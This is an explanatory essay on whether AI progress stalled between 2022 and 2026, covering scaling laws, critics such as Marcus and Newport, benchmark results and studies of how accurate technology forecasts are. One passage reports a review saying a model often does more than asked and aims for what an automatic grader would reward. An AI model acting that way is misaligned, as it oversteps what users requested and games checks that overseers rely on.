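A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In pretraining, developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, using back-propagation to raise the probability it gives to the word that comes next. They can improve the model by enlarging it and pretraining it on more text, which takes more computing power.

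In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If C is the computing power used and L is the model's average prediction error, then roughly

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where k is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. The next 11% takes ten times as much again. If the first model costs $10 million to train, the second costs $100 million and the third $1 billion. Diminishing returns on money are therefore part of the law, and a developer who runs into them has not shown that the law has failed.

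Prediction error is also only loosely related to what a model can do, because a modest gain in accuracy can look like a sudden new ability. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%.

The second method is reinforcement learning, in which developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. Suppose the model tries one problem 16 times and succeeds four times, for an average score of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the steps in each correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, there are no correct steps to make more likely.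 The method therefore works best where answers are easy to check and pretraining has made the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

Developers can also let a finished model do more computation when it answers. It may work through a problem step by step or, as The Decoder describes, generate several solutions and pick the best. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and something can recognise a correct answer, ten independent tries raise its chance to

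1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reports a more extreme example from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. He said that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute on a hand improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

### Gary Marcus in March 2022

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the first well-known claim of a halt on 10 March 2022, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence came from several places:

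- DeepMind and others had built models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and found that extra size helped less with truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense.
- Google researchers had concluded that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.
- When Marcus and a colleague described someone adding a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead."
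- In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time, a program built on symbolic rules beat the best neural network by about three to one.

Marcus granted that the models were getting more fluent, but he thought the central problem was reliable understanding, and that results on it had nearly stopped improving. He also argued that Kaplan's law was only an observed pattern and might stop holding, as other trends in computing had.

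OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and four days later. According to the company's technical report, it solved 92% of a set of primary-school math word problems, against 57% for GPT-3.5. The report attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining. Marcus had listed reasoning among the abilities in question and had doubted pretraining as a method, so his claim was wrong about early 2022. He was more accurate about reliability, since GPT-4 still invented facts.

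Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of it does argue this, and GPT-4 could not show whether the argument was right. But the remark about diminishing returns described the situation at the time, unlike the longer-range argument, which had no date.

Marcus also made a fair criticism of the optimists in the essay. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton had advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted that six years later it had not replaced any radiologists.

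### The disappointing training runs of November 2024

Two and a half years later, in November 2024, the doubts came from inside the industry. Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV republished, that three leading companies were "now seeing diminishing returns from their costly efforts to build newer models". OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been, and it did poorly on unfamiliar programming questions. Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of the company's expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

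Bloomberg relied on unnamed insiders, but Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, spoke openly. He told Hu and Tong that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Everyone is looking for the next thing," he said. According to reporters, the main reasons for the trouble were that developers had already used most of the good text that was easy to obtain and that each new model cost far more than the last.

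This claim was narrower than Marcus's because it concerned only one method. Some people drew broader conclusions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg, "The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of the scaling laws that he would "bet in favour of them continuing", though he was not certain.

Events over the next few months supported the narrow claim. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as a stopgap. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips, but the model did not clearly beat its competitors.

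But both articles also described the method that would replace larger pretraining runs. In September 2024, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, which combined reinforcement learning with extra computation when answering. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company reported the model's scores on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students.

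| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary model | 12% |
| o1, one answer per problem | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a scoring program | 93% |

A reader in November 2024 could therefore have known that developers were disappointed with pretraining and that other methods had just sharply improved results in mathematics. The mathematics results turned out to be the better guide to later progress, as in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

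### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users disliked it, thousands petitioned to get an older model back, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025). Within days, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh asked in The Conversation (2025) whether AI had just plateaued.

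Newport made the case most fully in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an article in The New Yorker. The magazine presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that "progress on large language models has stalled". Newport compared pretraining to building a car and the newer methods to tuning it, and argued that no amount of tuning would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. In a summary on his website, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while".

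Newport's claim went further than the 2024 reports because he thought the replacements for pretraining were also producing only narrow gains. He cited two studies of models that reason step by step. Apple researchers had found that the models' success on puzzles fell to zero beyond a modest level of complexity. Researchers at Arizona State University had called such reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanished on problems unlike the training examples.

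Marcus saw the same study as confirmation of an argument he had been making since 1998. In *GPT-5*, he called the model "just the latest incremental advance" and explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That definition is hard to prove wrong, since nearly every technology is stuck in some respect. The specific failures he listed were easier to check, and included breaking the rules of chess and mislabelling the parts of objects in pictures.

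Observers should have been cautious in August 2025 about concluding from GPT-5 that progress had stopped. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a test of larger pretraining runs. Newport himself described it as an attempt to refine and combine earlier products.

Observers were also comparing models released at unequal intervals. GPT-4 arrived 33 months after GPT-3, while GPT-5 arrived less than four months after o3, OpenAI's previous leading model. If a company releases a model every few months, each will be a small improvement on the last even if the company is progressing faster than before. Progress was faster in 2025 than in 2024 by METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, as Greenblatt noted at the time.

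The third warning came from ARC-AGI-2, one of the sceptics' own examples. It is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. Marcus pointed out that GPT-5 did worse on it than xAI's Grok 4. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives the scores as 9.9% and 16%. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% in May, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), so OpenAI's score had more than tripled in three months, and xAI's had risen even further.

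### What the tests showed next

Newport expected "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. The later ARC-AGI-2 scores on the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, look very different from that forecast.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
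| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

Most of the rise came within ten months of Newport's article. Companies could in principle have tuned their models to this kind of puzzle, but smaller teams made a similar gain in an ARC Prize contest where programs run on limited hardware without internet access. The contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

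The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a newer test made up of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Under 1% | Not listed |
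| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

Two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), give the November scores on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. Low scores that summer therefore came partly from how the test handled memory, and an observer who took them as a limit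 on reasoning would have been misled.

Extra computation can also greatly improve GPT-6 Astra's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 17.5% on the standard setup at the "low" reasoning setting, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, however, it scored 35.2%, more than at "low". On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

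ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because a program might need far more moves to work out a game. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not consider this proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

Scores rose similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It had access to software tools, which may account for part of the gain.

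### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems test a model without the risk that the answers were in its training text, as they may be for exam questions. AI began solving famous unsolved problems in 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems.

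In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under standard assumptions, fast algorithms cannot find even slightly better approximate solutions to many practical problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

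On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude and guided the approach until the model pulled ahead near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

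These proofs are strong evidence against the view that the models' reasoning fails on anything unlike their training examples. They are weaker evidence about how well the models can do everyday work. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and few jobs produce work that can be checked this way.

### Did pretraining slow down?

The sceptics of 2024 may have been right about pretraining even though progress continued. Orion, Claude 3.5 Opus and Grok 3 were all expensive, and each disappointed some people. Sutskever had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. The companies also put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models compute for longer before answering.

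There is also evidence that pretraining was still improving models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google researcher Oriol Vinyals credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said there were "no walls in sight". OpenAI likewise lists pretraining among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Vinyals and OpenAI were both promoting a product, and neither gave figures that would let an outsider separate the effect of pretraining from that of other factors.

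It may be impossible to cleanly separate the gains from pretraining from those of later methods. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that the pretrained model already produces occasionally, so better pretraining gives it more successes to strengthen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 with an openly available model and four modest graphics cards. Frieder compressed the model, had separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle, added a step to revise their answers, and used some reinforcement learning. He attributes the score to the combination of many such choices.

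Larger pretraining runs probably did bring less than their developers had hoped in 2024 and early 2025, while the other two methods produced most of the progress. Newport's mistake resembles that of Simon Newcomb, whose law about size held for aircraft of one design, which builders then changed. Newport had good reasons to doubt further gains from larger pretraining runs, but much weaker reasons to think the other two methods would yield only small gains. Those methods were less than a year old, and scores in mathematics were already rising quickly.

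Marcus can claim some credit for a different argument, made in 2022, that AI would need symbols as well as neural networks. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games by writing compact notes in a kind of algebra, which record where objects are, what the rules seem to be and which moves to make next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and found the notes "extraordinarily vindicating". But he had wanted engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods deliberately, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show whether its engineers did so or the network learned to write such notes in training.

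### Faults that remain

The models still give wrong answers to questions they could decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking them factual questions. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined the rest, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

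These percentages apply only to questions the model can't answer correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. At a guessing rate of 59%, it also gives about 24 wrong answers, so more than a quarter of the answers it gives are false. At a rate of 4%, it gives about two wrong answers. Marcus was right in 2025 that invented facts would persist, but the gap between the companies suggests that the problem depends heavily on how developers train and run a model and is not fixed for all language models.

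Some models are also poor at working out what a user wants. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges the request, does more than was asked, or aims for what an automatic grader would reward. Altman has conceded that OpenAI has more to do on "making the models nice to work with".

Everyday users may also miss improvements in the most capable models. Mowshowitz considers Claude Fable 5.2 a major advance for long and difficult tasks, but no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most ordinary purposes. In the month when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, someone who used AI mainly to draft letters could reasonably have concluded that it had stopped improving.

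In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check, and the Lean proofs of that autumn suggest AI may soon manage it. Marcus also expected GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world work and to do best where answers can be verified. The evidence since then mostly fits that expectation.

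### Disappointing business adoption

Other critics in 2024 and 2025 wrote about adoption and money, and said that AI was not paying off for businesses.

In June 2024 the bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* In the report, the bank's head of equity research, Jim Covello, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, since companies planned to spend about a trillion dollars on it. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in the same report that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years, which nobody can check until 2034.

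The same month, David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, calculated how much the AI industry would have to earn to justify its spending on data centres. Nvidia was heading for about $150 billion a year in chip sales. Chips make up roughly half the cost of running a data centre, so Cahn doubled the figure to $300 billion. He doubled it again to allow the companies using the data centres a 50% margin, which gave $600 billion a year, far more than anyone was then earning from AI.

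A year later, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most quoted figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their spending on generative AI. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public projects, so the precise percentage deserves little trust. But they also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used personal chatbots for work, though only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription.

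Newport collected similar doubts about revenue. The technology analyst Ed Zitron told him that generative AI was a $50 billion market, and Marcus put it at $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. Zitron had calculated that seven large technology companies spent $560 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 18 months and earned about $35 billion from AI. The gap was very large, though comparing the two totals exaggerates the problem because a data centre earns money for years after it opens.

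Sales have since grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and the AI Futures Project reported that it was in the $10 billion range by April 2026. Anthropic alone was then taking in about a fifth of what Zitron had expected from the whole market. Revenue on that scale shows that customers are willing to pay, but not that the customers' own profits have risen or that the companies building data centres will recover what they have spent.

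## How often technology forecasts prove right in larger samples

To measure how often technology forecasts prove right, researchers have to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out, and several have tried. A few famous mistakes cannot establish a track record. Two writers on the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), relied mainly on flight and nuclear energy to argue that experts can miss a breakthrough only a few years away. Ord grants that a confident dismissal by eminent scientists is a reason for doubt, but thinks their track record "just isn't good enough" for anyone to bet lives on it.

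### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Opening a discussion at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* reported the discussion at the time. Some newspapers left out Rutherford's conditions. For example, *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

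Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently left Berlin, later recalled thinking about Rutherford's statement as he walked through London that autumn. It occurred to him that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two, those two can split two more atoms, and after *n* steps there are 2ⁿ neutrons, or about a million billion after fifty steps.

In his main text, Ord dates this idea to the morning after the speech, but he acknowledges in a footnote that the date is disputed, as is how much Szilard had worked out. Szilard also had no suitable element. A physicist who knew him recalls on Web of Stories that Szilard tried beryllium and it did not work. The breakthrough came in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split, but even then nobody knew whether they released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Rutherford's statement,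 with its conditions, therefore remained true for about five years.

In 1939 Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and when they asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats Fermi's phrase without the number. Yudkowsky restates the ten percent as 90% confidence that the reaction was impossible, which sounds much more like a blunder.

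### The reply to Yudkowsky and Ord

Aird (2020) largely agrees with Ord's advice but thinks these cases support it less than they seem to (*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply posted on LessWrong). Rutherford's dismissal irritated Szilard into looking for a way round it, so Rutherford had not simply overlooked something that was about to happen anyway. Ord himself mentions a suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding the danger. Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" was a private remark that he reported seven years later. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

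Selection makes such estimates look worse. Suppose ten experts each give a different invention a 10% chance, and all ten are right about the odds. The chance that at least one of the inventions appears is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Writers looking for failed forecasts will then quote the one expert who doubted an invention that later appeared and ignore the other nine. Aird similarly argues that people searching for expert mistakes could find four good examples whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time, so the whole collection barely helps to show which is true.

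One reader of the reply objected that if a dismissal can provoke the very discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict. Another argued that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public as badly as one who is wrong. The same reader pointed out that Fermi, who was as well informed as anyone, thought a chain reaction probably impossible less than four years before he produced one. A third noted that even hand-picked cases are useful evidence if the set they come from is small. By this reasoning, if history contains only 100 technologies as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, at least 2% of them surprised almost everyone.

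That last argument sets a minimum for surprises among the most important technologies, which may be all Ord needs because he is concerned with rare disasters, but it does not show how often experts' dismissals are wrong. Aird also observes that governments developed nuclear weapons in wartime secrecy. Harry Truman learned of the American project only when he became president. The public's surprise in 1945 is therefore poor evidence about fields whose researchers publish their results, though one reader replied that AI companies might stop publishing too.

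### Predictions from 1890 to 1940, and for the year 2000

Historians can avoid some of this selection by gathering forecasts first and checking them afterwards. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

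Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This does not prove that the two were equally accurate, because with 100 predictions of each kind, a gap of ten percentage points could easily arise by chance and so would not be significant. But the result does count against the idea that either sceptics or enthusiasts were much better judges in general.

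The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

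Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks the computing and communications forecasts did better because capability in those fields was already rising steadily and costs were already falling by 1967, and these trends continued. The economist Kay draws a similar lesson from the book. Someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

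Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons for caution about the overall score:

- Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were.
- Many items were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed widely.
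- Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items.

Muehlhauser still thinks the two men were badly overconfident. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%. If they gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their average squared error was

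0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

A person who knew nothing and gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better.

### Later studies with stricter dates

Albright's judges decided whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Other researchers have also checked how close the forecast date was. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports, mostly by governments and international bodies, and could check the outcomes of 435. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the stated date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded.

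An earlier study from the same company, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), examined only technology and got a much lower figure using the same rule. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of the study's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did. Since 14% and 37% come from nearly the same method, the choice of documents must make a large difference, and neither number is a general success rate for technology forecasts.

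Kott and Perconti assessed 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about what military technology would exist in 2020. The forecasts came from sources that included official studies and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the overall accuracy was "quite high". Forecasts about systems for collecting and processing information were far more accurate than those about weapons and other systems with physical effects, a gap much like the one Albright found. But the standard was lenient, because a forecast passed if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it.

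| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Close to the stated date | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Close to the stated date | 37% |
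| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A complete system exists | "Quite high" |

Two of these studies also compared ways of forecasting. Mullins found that 48% of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, against 16% of those from panels of experts. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, which included some very odd items, such as a prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins concludes that every method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the statistical test showed only that the experts were not clearly worse than guessing.

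Fye et al. found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. Calling a field stalled is usually a claim about timing, so this is a reason to give more weight to performance trends than to reputation.

Both studies also found that forecasters gave dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late. However, Mullins could measure this error only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The other 187 had not come true, so there was no actual date to compare with the forecast. A prediction of flying taxis by 1990 that never came true would therefore not count as too early, which makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

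Success rates also depend on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and his admirers have claimed that his predictions were 86% accurate. Luu, a software engineer, checked the list behind the claim and got 7%. Two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, scored 3% and 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, the highest of anyone Luu examined, and mostly made cautious bets against other people's extravagant predictions. Luu thinks that deep knowledge of a subject helps, whereas Wise found no such effect. But Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, so Wise's comparison is probably fairer.

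### How many technologies recover from the trough

According to Gartner's hype cycle, a technology that falls from the "peak of inflated expectations" into the "trough of disillusionment" then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to steady, widespread use. Gartner publishes a chart each year that places current technologies along this curve. In August 2024 the chart showed generative AI past the peak and heading for the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). The chart follows expectations and adoption, so the large gains that AI models made over the next two years do not show that Gartner was wrong.

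In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany compared twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, from his firm, Icon Ventures, concludes that Gartner's placements had held up "Not that well." Few technologies had passed through the whole curve, so a disappointed investor could not rely on waiting for a recovery. Many technologies died out, and Gartner often missed major ones even while they were becoming mainstream, according to *Worth Reading*, a short summary of the analysis. The same year, the innovation scholars Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the hype cycle pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies that cast doubt on the model.

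In August 2024, The Economist estimated that about a fifth of technologies go through the full hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. If both estimates describe the same technologies, then out of every 100, about 50 enter the trough, of which 20 recover and complete the cycle and 30 do not. The other 50 never enter the trough, and some of them spread without any crash.

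Schmoch found double booms in 22 of 44 technologies, which could imply a recovery rate of 50 to 67%. A rate of 40% is lower, but the two figures measure different things because Schmoch counted patents.

Gartner's choice of technologies also affects any rate that researchers calculate from its charts. Gartner makes the charts for clients who want to know which emerging technologies matter to their business. According to WHYY's *Believe the hype*, the full report costs $7,500, and its buyers are mostly entrepreneurs and large companies, and perhaps hedge funds. A technology therefore tends to appear only after it has attracted commercial attention. Ideas that failed in obscurity are missing, which makes technologies in general look more successful than they are. Technologies that spread quietly may also be missing, which would make technologies in general look less successful.

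Gartner can also drop a technology from the chart, which is easy to mistake for failure. In an invented example, 100 technologies enter the trough, 40 recover on the chart, and Gartner drops the other 60 because clients have lost interest. If 15 of those 60 later succeed under new names, as expert systems did when companies sold them as "business logic", the true recovery rate is 55%, but a researcher who relied on the charts alone would report 40%. Some of the remaining 45 may also recover after the study ends.

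### What these rates imply for sceptics

Almost all these studies scored forecasts that something would happen, but they still give a rough idea of how a sceptic would have done. Someone who rejected all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts would have been right about 55% of the time overall, but only about 20% on computers and communications.

Sceptics usually have a shorter period in mind than 33 years. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a 45% chance over 33 years is about 1.8% a year for all fields together, and an 80% chance is about 4.8% a year for computers and communications. The table shows how often a sceptic would be right for several deadlines.

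| "It will not arrive within ..." | All fields | Computers and communications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 95% |
| 5 years | 91% | 78% |
| 10 years | 83% | 61% |
| 33 years | 55% | 20% |

On these assumptions, a sceptic who says "not within five years" is usually right even in the fastest-moving field, but is wrong more than twice as often there as in technology generally. The chance of arrival was probably not constant, since few of the innovations were likely to arrive in 1968. Short-term sceptics would then have been right even more often in the early years and less often later.

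The table may also help explain Wise's result. When about half the predicted changes eventually happen, people who predict change and people who predict none will each be right about half the time. Sceptics could therefore still be right nearly every time about the coming year, consistent with Wise's finding.

These rates are only a loose guide to how often fields that observers call stalled later break out. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely, so an ordinary stalled field may have a smaller chance of success. Many of the innovations also arrived gradually. Business computing, for example, spread over decades, so its success does not count as a breakout. A sceptic may also know something useful, such as that the leading method has stopped improving, and none of these studies measured how much such knowledge improves forecasts.

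One small study included explicit predictions that things would not happen. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But the combined score does not show whether they were better at predicting what would happen or what would not, and perhaps few of the developments were technological.

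A reader of Aird's reply suggested starting instead from a list of sudden jumps in technological progress and looking up what experts had expected before each one. This would be a fairer sample than the usual anecdotes and could show how often experts saw a breakout coming, but it would omit every field that stayed stalled. To find out how often judgments of stagnation are wrong, researchers would have to collect dated judgments before checking which fields broke out.

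## What funding, publications, citations and test results showed in advance

Large samples of forecasts show how often forecasters were right, but they rarely record the evidence forecasters could have used. The eight cases supply some of that evidence, counting AI before 2012 as two cases because expert systems stalled and neural networks broke out. The table shows whether each kind of evidence led the outcome, lagged behind it or misled observers. A dash means that histories of the field contain no useful count.

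| Case | Verdict of the time | Outcome | Money and people | Papers and patents | Tests of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1901–03 | Stalled, perhaps insoluble | Broke out in 1903 | Misled: the large grant went to Langley | Lagged: patents surged from 1907 | Led: the Wrights' glides got longer |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Booming | Fizzled, apart from narrow uses | Misled: spending and attendance rose | — | Misled: machines got faster but no more capable |
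| Neural networks, 1969–2012 | Dead end | Broke out in 2012 | Lagged: few people until the 2010s | Misled: textbooks gave them little space | Led by up to three years: speech, traffic signs |
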